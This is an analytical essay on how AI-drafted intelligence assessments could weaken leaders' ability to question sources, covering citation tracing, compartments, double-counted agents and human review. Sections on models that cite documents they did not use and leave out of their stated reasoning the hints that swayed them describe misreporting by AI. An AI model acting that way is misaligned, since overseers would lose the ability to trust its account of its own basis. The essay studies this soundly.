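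Error rates vary across these results, and newer models may do better. Analysts can still catch this kind of error by reading the cited report, if they have access to it and enough time.

It is harder to notice that a model cited a document it didn't use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this in *Cited but Unused*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a set of passages, replaced a fact such as a date with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that gave the false fact had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had answered from memory. In six small models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the answers came from memory, and within one family the larger models generally had higher rates. The rate also depended on the size of the change. In the two models used to test this, moving a date by two to five years produced rates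 of 4.6 and 8.5 per cent.

The four larger models still attached a citation to 89 to 100 per cent of the answers they gave from memory. Automatic checkers that test whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at detecting these answers. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model reported the altered date, gave the one it had learned and flagged the source as apparently wrong, as a good analyst would.

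A small change to a passage can make a model cite it wrongly. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, and left the passage that supported the answer untouched. On two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for about one claim in seven. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, but cited the plot of a Batman cartoon. Three models given further training that rewarded correct answers did no better than the model they were based on.

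Citing a report that the model did not use may be harmless if the report supports the claim, because an analyst can judge the claim on that report. It is dangerous when the draft's confidence depends on something else. A model might call an attack "likely" because thousands of old news articles link rail movements with invasions, and then cite the scheduler. The president would ask about the scheduler and the CIA would answer truthfully, but they would never discuss the main reason for the word "likely".

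### Asking the model for its reasons

Someone could ask the system why it rated an attack as likely. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning matches what influenced the answer by adding a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

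AI models often don't disclose what influenced their answers. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic found that reasoning models acknowledged the influence of some kinds of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. In the paper's own experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but left it out of their answer in 55.4 per cent of cases. An agency that kept the full reasoning could identify the hint's influence in those cases, but a leader who read only the answer could not.

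A model's stated reasons can be faithful even if they don't mention the hint, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues after testing small and medium-sized models. In earlier work reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), results varied with the model and the task, and reasoning models did considerably better than others in one comparison. But even an accurate account is of little use to a president if it omits the source.

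People, too, often give plausible but wrong explanations of their own choices, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). An analyst's account of why the trains seemed decisive may be no better than a model's. But the president needs that account less if the analyst can say which report mentioned the trains and whom to call about it. The account's reliability matters much more when the citation is wrong and the president has only the stated reasons to judge by.

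### Material absorbed in training

Agencies can also fine-tune a model by training it on their own reports, so that it picks up the background and vocabulary of a subject. An article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, describes such work inside classified networks. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers in the model and ordinarily keeps no record of which report changed which number. If the scheduler's earlier reports were in the training material, the model might write that the army prefers to move tanks at night without retrieving any report that says so. The Mack Institute points out that a model trained on classified information may base an answer on it without reciting it.

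American intelligence rules were written for papers and files. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) argues that these rules assume information moves in "discrete, traceable units" that officials can tag, oversee and delete, and that AI models have made this assumption false.

Being able to delete reports matters because agencies sometimes discover that a source was lying. When the CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004, a retrieval system could have removed them from its database the same day and listed every draft that cited them, something the agencies still couldn't do in 2005. But a model trained on his almost 100 reports would have kept producing sentences influenced by them.

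Training a model on intelligence reports is the part of fusion that comes closest to destroying the record of which sources support a claim. The original reports may survive, and someone could search them for those most likely to have led the model to the claim. But showing which reports mattered would generally require retraining the model without them, which an agency is unlikely to manage while a president waits for an answer.

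### What the system may read

Compartments create a dilemma for any fusion system. Suppose an analyst who studies the satellite image is not cleared for the compartment that holds the scheduler's reports. A system limited to the analyst's permissions would draft from the image and the intercepted call, and might conclude that the army was preparing its spring exercise. The draft would give no sign that a report was missing. British officials had this problem without AI in 2002, when MI6 kept its new report from the experts. According to a passage reproduced by the Iraq Inquiry, the Joint Intelligence Committee "had no reason to know" that the experts had not examined it.

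A system that read across compartments would have better evidence and might rightly conclude that an attack was likely. But it couldn't cite the scheduler's report without revealing to the analyst that the report existed. If it left out the citation, the analyst would have no way to defend the judgment. Even without the citation, the analyst could guess that the CIA had an agent if the draft changed from "roughly even chance" to "likely" on a day with no new images or intercepts.

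Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) favour the stricter option for businesses. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, they argue that a system should use a document only if everyone who will receive the answer may read it. Filtering the finished answer is not enough, because filters can't detect whether a sentence came from restricted training material. Access checks on retrieval can work very well. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, cites a test in which checks inside the database cut unauthorised retrieval from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries. It also cites systems that remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of the documents had wrong labels.

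Bhatt and colleagues would let people use a trained model only if they are allowed to read every document it was trained on. They concede that very few people, or none, might qualify to use a model trained on all of an organisation's restricted files. They therefore look for a large group of users who are all allowed to read every document in a large set. Enlarging either the group or the set tends to shrink the other.

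If an intelligence service applied this rule, a president could lawfully use a model trained on every compartment, because presidents are exempt from need-to-know. The analysts and briefers who would normally check the model's answers could not use it, so the president would have fewer people to consult about this model than about one trained on fewer compartments.

A retrieval system can withhold restricted reports without losing track of them, as long as it records every report it used, including those it can't show. It could add a note to the draft that restricted reporting affected the judgment, with the name of an officer the analyst can call. This would not work for a human source so sensitive that even the existence of the reporting is secret, but for most compartments it seems much better than giving the analyst no notice.

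### Two reports or one

Fusion is useful because several reports that agree are usually stronger evidence than one. How much stronger depends on whether they have separate origins.

Suppose that before any report about trains arrives, an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack, or odds of 1 to 4. The analyst also thinks such a report is four times as likely to arrive if an attack is coming as if one is not, so each report multiplies the odds by 4. After the scheduler's report, the odds are 4 to 4, or 50 per cent. Then an allied service sends a report about tank trains from "a transport official with good access".

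If the official is a different person with separate information, the odds become 16 to 4:

1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, which is a probability of 80 per cent.

But if the official is the scheduler, who has sold the same story twice, the second report adds nothing:

1/4 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 50 per cent.

On the American scale, 50 per cent is a "roughly even chance" and 80 per cent is at the top of "likely". A president might reasonably wait at 50 per cent and mobilise at 80. If the scheduler sold his story to a third service and the analyst counted that report too, the estimate would reach 94 per cent, even though all three reports came from the same lunch.

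Source protection already causes this error among human analysts. *Stung by Exiles' Role, C.I.A. Orders a Shift in Procedures* (Jehl, 2004) reports a speech in which Jami Miscik, who ran the CIA's analysis, told her staff that a review of the prewar reporting on Iraq had found cases in which "a single source has different source descriptions". An analyst who saw two descriptions could easily think that two people agreed. The review also found reports that called their source reliable although the information came from someone else, about whom the agency knew little. Tenet gave his subordinates 30 days to find a permanent solution, but his order covered only the CIA, not the other agencies whose reports its analysts read. The same confusion reached the President's Daily Brief, which attributed claims to "multiple sources" when they rested mainly on one.

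Language models can make the same mistake. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had little to go on except the news reports they were shown. The model phi4 accepted 21 per cent of the claims when shown one report and 90 per cent when shown three identical reprints from different outlets. For the smaller Llama 3.2, the figure rose from 6 to 71 per cent. Telling these two models that all the reports were copies of one wire story made no significant difference.

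Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, accepted 76 per cent of claims with three identical reports and all claims with three differently worded ones. It accepted none when told that the identical reports were copies, but still accepted 36 per cent when told that the differently worded reports were rewrites of one story. Agents' reports are more like the rewrites, since each service writes its own text and descriptor. Software that compares wording is unlikely to detect such rewording. The detector that Metales and colleagues used caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles that each of three models had reworded.

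More recent models can weight reports from the same source very well if they are told how the reports are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, told models exactly how far such reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the right weight. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three copies nearly the weight of three independent reports. Even the strongest models still need to know where the reports came from, and source protection removes that information before the reports reach them.

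Counting each source only once can also be wrong. If the scheduler counts wagons on three different nights, his second and third reports add something, though less than reports from two other people would. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, three agreeing reports from one source were worth between one and three independent reports, depending on how far they shared the same errors. When the reports shared a source but had independent errors, telling the two best models to count each source once raised their root-mean-square error from almost zero to about 20 percentage points.

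Fusion could also create false agreement. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that AI systems that share a model family, search the same documents or rely on the same upstream tool may provide much less independent information than their separate messages suggest. If three agencies use the same model to summarise the colonel's call, and it misreads his joke about "going on a trip", all three summaries will wrongly report that he is going to war.

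No published study seems to compare how often human analysts and fusion systems count one agent twice, so it isn't clear that fusion will make the error more frequent, but it will probably make the error harder to notice. An analyst who reads both reports may wonder why each mentions exactly eleven trains and the 14th of the month, but the summary "two sources report tank movements" omits those details.

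But software could do better than either if the agencies allowed it to. A program inside the CIA's most restricted compartment could check whether two reports came from the same agent and give the analyst only the answer, without exposing anyone. The program would need the agents' true identities, which the CIA might not want to give to any software, and it wouldn't help with the allied report unless the ally also identified its source.

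### Citations that software keeps

A defender of the continuity argument can reply that the lost links are an engineering fault. ODNI's *Source Citations* already gives American agencies a machine-readable standard for encoding the sources of an assessment, partly so that people can trace a judgment back to the information collectors supplied. It supports ODNI's directives on sourcing, including Directive 206. A fusion system could keep these codes with the text and log every passage it gave the model, so that no link depended only on what the model wrote.

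This is a good reply for retrieved reports. A log would keep the label on the file and record which reports the model received, though not which of them influenced the draft. To find that out, an analyst could adapt the test that Abbas and colleagues used. The analyst would change eleven trains to two, or remove the scheduler's report, and run the system again. If the new draft still contains "likely", the judgment rests on something else. Nobody can make a human analyst forget a report and reconsider, so a machine's judgment could be easier to test in this respect than a person's.

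Agencies would have to keep the logs and save the exact version of the model, and someone would have to run the test. The logs also wouldn't cover what the model learned in training. An intelligence unit of the US Air Force has asked researchers, in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, how to verify that summaries written by language models remain traceable to their sources. But a citation code identifies a report, not the agent behind it, so the draft on the tanks could cite the CIA's report and the ally's report correctly, with both links intact, and still count the scheduler as two sources.

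## What becomes of the analysts when machines draft assessments

An analyst who noticed that two reports mentioned eleven trains could call the reports officer and ask whether the CIA and its ally were paying the same man. The third premise of the removal argument is that AI fusion displaces the people who would make that call. They may keep their jobs and continue to sign assessments while a machine does the reading that once made them worth consulting.

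### What the CIA has announced

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said at an event in Washington on 9 April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had generated an intelligence report with AI for the first time. The agency next planned to add AI "coworkers" to the software that analysts use. They would sort incoming material, flag trends, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and help to draft key judgments. Government Executive reported that humans would stay involved. Ellis expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own.

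News outlets differ on how much people were involved in the first report. In Defense One, Ellis says only that the CIA used AI to generate it. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes furthest, saying it was written "without human involvement". All three descriptions could be accurate if software wrote the whole text and an officer read it before it was distributed. Neither Defense One nor Semafor mentions the report's subject, its readers or any checks on it. At most, the coverage shows that the CIA can produce a report without a human author.

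Ellis also said that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", which is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgments. The key judgment about the tanks is that an attack within two weeks is likely, and choosing "likely" over "roughly even chance" is a large part of the thinking. An analyst who starts from a machine's "likely" can change it, but needs a reason to do so.

Officials have since promised to keep people in charge, without specifying what those people must know. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said on 30 June that "only people can decide which is the right way to go" (Insurance Journal, 2026). He also said that the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Insurance Journal also reports that the Pentagon's revised principles on choosing targets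 would let AI initiate an action, as only people have done until now, while people monitor it.

Intelligence chiefs also want staff with different skills. In September Ellis called for a more technology-focused workforce, MeriTalk reports. Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, had said in a December 2025 speech that its officers must be as comfortable with lines of code as with human sources.

Offices may be changing more slowly than speeches suggest. If a revolution in automating white-collar work is under way, "you wouldn't know it at the Pentagon", Canter wrote in *Automating the Action Officer* (2026). Canter was writing about staff officers rather than intelligence analysts, but both work in large, secretive bureaucracies that are slow to adopt new software.

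### Author, reviewer and signatory

Suppose software drafts the warning about the tanks and an analyst's name goes on it. The analyst could have done a lot of work on it or very little.

An author has read the scheduler's report, the image and the intercept and decided what they mean together. Analysts who use software to find reports or tidy their prose are still authors. A reviewer starts from the machine's draft, opens some of the reports it cites, and can change or reject it. A signatory approves a text they could not have written, perhaps because forty drafts arrived overnight, or because they are an expert on artillery and the draft is about railways. A signatory can confirm that the draft has citations, a likelihood and a level of confidence, but not that the likelihood is right.

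Any of these analysts can truthfully tell a briefer "I approved it". But they are not equally able to answer when the president asks how the source knows, because the five abilities needed to answer for a source are unevenly spread among them.

| Ability | Author | Reviewer | Signatory | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the claim | Yes, from having read the reports | Yes, given working citations and time to open them | Only by asking the system | Yes for reports in its log, no for what it absorbed in training |
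| Judge the source | As far as the descriptor and the reports officer allow | The same, but mainly for sources the draft treats as important | Barely | Can work out a record from files it may read, but cannot meet the source |
| Admit what is unknown | Usually | Gaps in the cited reports, but seldom a report the draft left out | Only what the draft admits | Can list gaps, but not what its permissions hide |
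| Go back to the collector | Yes, and knows what to ask | Yes, but may miss the question that matters | Can pass on a leader's question | Can send a question, but a person must put it to the agent |
| Bear the consequences | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Machines are best at tracing, provided the records are good. Ratcliffe has described an "aggressive data sprint" to standardise the CIA's data and combine its holdings, according to The Record.

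Software could also help to judge sources. A program with access to the scheduler's file could have detected that his two wrong reports were both second-hand and added this to the descriptor, which the reports officer did not do. It could not have taken account of the pause before "eleven" unless the case officer had written it down.

Going back to the collector with a question works only if other people cooperate. Software can write a sensible question and send it at once, but someone in the spying arm has to decide whether it justifies a risky meeting with an agent. That person may well take a call from a trusted colleague more seriously than one of many automated queries.

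A machine cannot meaningfully bear the consequences of a wrong answer. An agency can withdraw a model after a bad mistake, but the person whose career is at risk is the officer who approved the draft or bought the system.

A signatory has the rank and takes the blame, but knows almost nothing about the source. The machine can supply some of that knowledge, so the pair may do better than either alone. If the president asks how the source knows, the signatory can have the system find the report, then ring the reports officer and return with an answer the next morning, about as fast as an author could. The pair does worst when nobody asks, whereas an author bothered by the word "indirect" might raise it with the briefer unprompted. In 2002 Tony Blair needed to hear that chemical weapons experts had not seen MI6's new report, but he had no reason to ask.

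As a defender of the continuity argument could point out, agency heads have always approved assessments on countries they have never had time to study. But they can send for the author, and the agency has no such person if software wrote the draft and nobody else read the reports.

### British officials in a simulated crisis

How leaders would react to such drafts is uncertain. Hughes and colleagues did their research between June 2023 and January 2024, when language models were much weaker, so their results are partly out of date. In their simulated crisis, senior officials received invented results from a plausible machine-learning system and examined them much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to determine its cause. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and wanted other kinds of sources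 to confirm the findings.

The officials also considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room to question, and one official would not have made a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model". Those who understood AI led the discussion, and the others were left out of parts of it. "I know so little about AI," one official said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

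This supports the claim in the removal argument that leaders question intelligence through people. But the expert in the room could answer questions only about the model. On the tank warning, the expert could tell the president how often the system misreads rail movements, but nothing about the scheduler. AI therefore gives leaders the model to ask about as well as the source, and few advisers could answer questions about both.

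Hughes and colleagues recommended short expert briefings before high-stakes meetings and a formal scheme for accrediting AI systems, since the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for them. They expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became familiar, and thought the briefings might eventually become unnecessary. Two years later, Ratcliffe told an audience that the CIA had to move fast, so at least one agency was less willing to wait for assurance than the officials in the exercise. If the prediction is right, leaders will become less likely to ask questions about a machine's draft, and an agency will have less reason to keep an analyst who can answer them.

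### How well people check a machine's draft

When agencies promise human involvement, they mostly mean that people will review the model's output. Hughes and colleagues pointed out that a reviewer needs more subject knowledge than the model has to judge whether its output is relevant, and that checking the output by hand can use up the time the model saved.

Experiments in other fields suggest that reviewers miss many errors. In "Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians" (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for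 the doctors whose advice was sound. The gap shows that the doctors missed many of the errors, even with the whole case in front of them. The trial was small, and it had no group working without AI, so it does not show that the doctors would have done better alone.

In "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial" (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot that was set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with working without the chatbot, accuracy in the first of three experiments was about 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. In a later experiment, the researchers paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had got it right. This helped, but a wrong chatbot still lowered their scores. This matters for the last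 of the five abilities because it suggests that having something to lose makes a reviewer more careful but not reliable.

People also seem to check AI output less when they trust the AI more. In "The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking" (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort. Relying on a good tool may also be sensible, since an analyst who has accepted fifty sound drafts in a row has some reason to read the next one quickly.

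None of these studies involved intelligence analysts, who might do better. Analysts learn to be sceptical of what they read, and colleagues in several agencies review the same draft. But Qazi's doctors could read everything relevant to the diagnosis, whereas an analyst may lack access to a report the draft relies on. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, the people solving puzzles also found out whether they were right. An analyst who approves a warning of an attack that never comes may not learn whether the warning was wrong or the enemy changed its mind.

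An agency can make its reviewers more careful. One of the British participants in the study by Hughes and colleagues wanted "meaningful bumps in the road" that would make people stop and question a machine's output. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested something similar in "To Trust or to Think" (2021). They made some people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, or wait for it, or ask for it. These people followed wrong recommendations less often than people who received an explanation with each one, but they liked the designs less. In the tank example, an analyst could read the three reports and write down a likelihood before the machine shows its own. The analyst would then be an author again, but the agency would lose much of the time the machine had saved.

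A harder problem arises if the machines become better than the analysts. In "When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when they were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when it was better. The experiments predate today's models, but if the pattern still holds, letting analysts overrule software that judges troop movements more accurately than they do could make warnings less accurate. Removing the analysts could leave the president with no one to question. An agency could keep them to investigate sources and answer questions while limiting their power to change the software's estimate of the likelihood, but it would then be asking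 them to take the blame for judgments they were not allowed to make.

### What new analysts would no longer learn

Most of today's reviewers learned the work by writing assessments themselves, so tests on them may overstate how well human review of machine drafts will work in the future. An essay in the CIA's journal in June 2026, by a professor at the National Intelligence University, considers how generative AI may change analysts over time. It reports no new experiment, but explains that junior analysts develop judgment partly by discussing their drafts with mentors. If a machine writes the draft, some of those discussions may never take place. The professor expects analysts to become arbiters of the machine's reasoning, and expects reviewers higher up to have to judge how credible that reasoning is.

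The model can also influence an analyst before there is a draft to check. An analyst who asks it for possible explanations of the trains and gets "attack", "exercise" and "bluff" will probably weigh those three, and may not think of a fourth, such as an army moving its tanks to a repair yard. Checking the draft's citations would not reveal the omission.

The professor wants agencies to mark which parts of a product came from AI, record the prompts, and investigate when a machine's judgment leads to a mistake. Marking those parts would help a leader's briefer, who could find out before the president asked whether a person or a program had chosen the word "likely", but it would not make the person who signs the assessment any better informed.

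The damage could be slow to appear. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo*, published in the same journal, that digital platforms which reward speed and easy reading can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that this rarely causes immediate errors. An agency could therefore move its analysts from writing assessments to approving machine drafts over several years without any drop in the quality of the assessments, and discover that its analysts understood less only when a leader asked about something that was not in the draft.

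### More time for the sources

But AI could also give analysts more time to learn about sources. Analysts spend much of their day on transcription, searching and formatting, none of which teaches them anything about an agent's motives. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by Deloitte, a consultancy, that AI could save an analyst who works with all kinds of sources more than 45 days a year. An analyst who spent even five of those days with reports officers might have heard about the scheduler's two bad second-hand reports long before the tanks moved.

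AI could also improve what the analyst learns in that time. Participants in the British study thought it could help validate sources by comparing their reports or flagging anything abnormal, such as a railway clerk suddenly reporting on missile tests. If software kept the record of analysts' decisions that the practitioners in The Cipher Brief want, a successor could answer questions about a source years after the analyst had left, which is often impossible today.

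Whether this happens depends on what agencies do with the saved time. Ellis said that managing teams of AI agents was meant to increase the speed and scale of the work, which suggests more assessments per analyst. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues that American agencies risk becoming obsolete unless they change radically to meet their customers' demands. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), also from the CIA's journal, proposes replacing the traditional sequence with a system in which collection, analysis and delivery to readers happen at the same time and adapt to one another. That would get a warning to the president sooner, but it might also leave analysts no natural pause in which to call the reports officer.

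Saving analysts time does not give them access to restricted reporting either. The British experts who never saw MI6's report in September 2002 lacked access to it, not time to read it. For AI to improve analysts' knowledge of sources, an agency would have to give them both time and access, and reward them for using both. The agency could test for improvement by counting how often analysts contact collectors about a source before and after it introduces the software. If contact increases, the removal argument's third premise is wrong for that agency, even if machines write most of the drafts.

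### Losses that AI did not cause

American agencies have been losing expertise and candour for reasons unrelated to AI, and it would be easy to blame the software for them.

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed Michael Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The council had recently judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing a criminal gang's operations in the United States, which undercut President Trump's legal case for deporting alleged members. Gabbard's office said the dismissals were meant to end the politicisation of intelligence. In August the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose early assessment had found that American strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few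 months. Trump had said the strikes destroyed the programme. The same month, Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials.

Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, writes that the firings and revocations are teaching intelligence officers that only silence will protect their jobs. This distorts the last of the five abilities, bearing the consequences of an answer. Penalties for careless answers make people careful, but penalties for unwelcome answers mean that the analyst who knows most about a source has the most to lose by speaking. The removal argument can't count that analyst as someone a leader can question, even though no machine has displaced anyone.

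A machine might be more candid than an analyst because it has no job to protect, but officials choose the model, write its instructions and decide what counts as a sound draft. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 of its products from the past decade, on the grounds that they fell short of the agency's standards and were not independent of politics. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed. Seven weeks later, Ellis announced the software that would compare analysts' drafts with those standards. Such software could catch real bias in every draft if the standards are fair, but if officials have distorted them, it would apply the distortion just as thoroughly, without officials having to dismiss any analysts.

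*À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au détriment de l'analyse* (Intelligence Online, November 2026) described the CIA as strengthening its operations at the expense of analysis. This counts both for and against the removal argument. Stronger operations could mean more case officers who know a source personally. But with fewer or weaker analysts, those officers would have fewer colleagues to tell them that a warning of war depends on their source.

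We can tell these causes apart by considering what would have happened without the software. Collins and Langan-Riekhof would still have lost their posts, but an analyst who signs forty machine drafts a night would not be signing that many. Some cases will have both causes, because an agency that has driven out its analysts has more reason to let software write the drafts, and using the software makes it easier to manage without them.

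## If leaders see little already, how much can AI take away?

Losing a small protection can matter a lot if it is the only one, as when someone takes down a house's only smoke alarm. So the premise of the continuity argument, that leaders already see little of the sourcing, doesn't show that AI would do little harm by reducing what they see. Whether the loss would matter that much depends on how often leaders' questions expose a bad source now, and how often they would if machines wrote the drafts.

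### Three steps to catching a bad source

Call a source bad if somebody in the government knows a fact about it that ought to make a leader trust it much less. The scheduler is a bad source on the tank trains because both of his earlier second-hand reports were wrong. A leader catches a bad source by learning the damaging fact before acting on the report, which takes three steps:

1. The leader, or someone on the leader's staff, asks about the source.
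2. The question reaches a person who knows the flaw.
3. That person answers candidly and the leader understands the answer.

The chance of a catch is the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the step before. The second, for example, is the chance of reaching the right person once somebody has asked.

In July 2003 reporters asked how President George W. Bush and his national security advisor could have been unaware that the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted a claim about Iraq and African uranium. An official replied that they "did not read footnotes in a 90-page document", according to the White House's *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003). The doubt was on page 84, and no rule kept Bush from seeing it, but apparently nobody asked about it.

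The second step would have failed if Tony Blair had questioned his weapons experts about the MI6 report, because they had never seen it. The third can fail even when a leader is sceptical. In a December 2002 exchange reprinted in Time, Bush asked about the evidence on Iraq's weapons, "this is the best we've got?" George Tenet, the CIA's director, told him it was "a slam-dunk case". Tenet later said he had meant that the public presentation could be made stronger. If so, Bush may have misunderstood him. Leaders can also struggle to understand an honest answer. Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson had trouble with key terms and statistics, as Hughes and colleagues mention.

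### One set of figures, two conclusions

Nobody has measured these probabilities. The numbers below are invented, and only illustrate how the argument works.

| Situation | Someone asks | Question reaches a person who knows | Answer is candid and understood | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sourcing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 32% |
| Compartmented sourcing, human analysts | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 12% |
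| Compartmented sourcing, machine draft, no informed analyst | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 2% |

In the first row, analysts and a leader's staff can read the whole file on a source. The second row roughly describes the present system. In the third, software has merged the reports and the person who signed the draft has not weighed them, though someone might still happen to call the right reports officer.

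Out of 100 bad sources, leaders would catch 32 without secrecy, 12 with secrecy, and 2 with both secrecy and AI. Defenders of the continuity argument are right that secrecy prevents 20 catches and AI only 10, and that leaders were already missing 88 of the 100 bad sources before AI. But defenders of the removal argument are also right that AI eliminates five-sixths of the catches that secrecy had left.

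However, a government that refuses to let software write its assessments won't win back the 20 catches, because the compartments will stay either way. Its choice is between 12 catches and 2, so the size of the earlier loss shouldn't affect the decision. "Five-sixths" can also mislead, since a fall from 1.2 per cent to 0.2 per cent is the same proportion and would hardly matter. The decision should depend on the number of extra misses and the harm each could do. On these figures, leaders would miss one more bad source in every ten. If a crisis depended on a bad source once every five years, that would mean one more miss in fifty years, but that miss could lead to a war.

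Even the claim that secrecy lowers the chance of a catch twice as much as AI does depends on which came first. If agencies had adopted machine drafting while their files were still open, a leader's staff could have read the scheduler's file themselves, so the middle probability might have been 0.4 and the chance of a catch 16 per cent. AI would then have lowered that chance by 16 percentage points, and secrecy, arriving later, by another 14. Leaders can manage fairly well with either an open file or an informed analyst, and they do worst when they have neither.

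### Changing the numbers

If the first and last probabilities stay at 0.5 and 0.8, the chance of a catch is 40 per cent of the middle probability. The middle value of 0.05 is pessimistic. The CIA's stated plans keep people involved, which would probably make it higher. A signatory with a well-documented system might raise it to 0.2, which would make the chance of a catch 8 per cent.

AI could also improve on the present. Software could record which officer handles each source and forward a leader's question to that officer, even inside a compartment the analyst can't enter. If that raised the middle probability to 0.6, leaders would catch 24 per cent of bad sources, twice as many as now. The removal argument therefore holds only for systems that leave the middle probability below 0.3, and an agency has a good deal of control over whether its system does.

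Making leaders more suspicious achieves much less if nobody can answer their questions. Even among the wary officials in the simulated crisis that Hughes and colleagues ran, only a minority asked for technical details such as how the models had been trained or how the system had performed in the past. If machine drafts led leaders to ask about 80 per cent of bad sources instead of 50, but the middle probability stayed at 0.05, they would catch 3.2 per cent of bad sources.

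The amount AI can take away also depends on how often leaders ask now. If they ask about only one bad source in ten, they catch 2.4 per cent of bad sources today and would catch 0.4 per cent with uninformed machine drafting. That is still a loss of five-sixths, but only 2 percentage points. The loss is also smaller if leaders already get poor answers, such as the strong assurances about Curveball from a CIA analyst who was sincere but wrong. If only 40 per cent of answers from people who know the flaw are candid and understood, the loss is 5 percentage points instead of 10.

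### How often leaders ask and how long they wait

There seems to be no public record of how often leaders ask about sources or how long they wait for an answer. The best evidence is *First Callers* (Treverton 2013), a CIA-published study of how three presidents used the President's Daily Brief. It draws on interviews and oral histories, so most of it is officials' memories of themselves, which may be selective.

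How much briefers were questioned varied a great deal between presidents. Under George H. W. Bush, the national security advisor, Brent Scowcroft, and his deputy, Robert Gates, questioned the briefers before the president saw them. Gates recalled asking, "Do you have any evidence for that?" Bill Clinton asked relatively few follow-up questions, and for part of 1993 the briefers had no direct access to him. Michael Morell, who briefed George W. Bush, compared the briefings to sitting seven or eight exams every morning with someone who would "fire questions at you nonstop", according to WHYY's *Sept. 11 revealed the importance and limits of the president's daily briefing*.

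KALW (2016) reported that Barack Obama preferred to read the President's Daily Brief and that officials relayed any questions to the agencies. Donald Trump attended only 12 briefings on it between his inauguration in January 2025 and early May, less than one a week, according to a Politico report cited in The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*. A president who misses the briefing can still send a question, but must first decide that it is worth the effort.

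None of this shows how many of the questions were about sources. Few may have been, as a remark by Scowcroft, quoted by Treverton, suggests. He said that decision-makers accept facts from intelligence "pretty much wholesale", trust interpretations a little less, and treat predictions with much scepticism. "An attack is likely" is obviously a prediction, and a president may well challenge it. "The army wants a line kept clear for eleven trains" looks like a fact, although it is only what one man said another man had told him. Leaders may therefore ask fewer questions about this kind of statement, even though it depends more on its source.

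Briefers answered what they could on the spot and otherwise came back with an answer later that day or the next morning. That is fast enough for a president who has two weeks to decide about the tanks, if the right person is available and willing to talk. No one has published response times for questions that had to go into a restricted compartment or to a foreign service.

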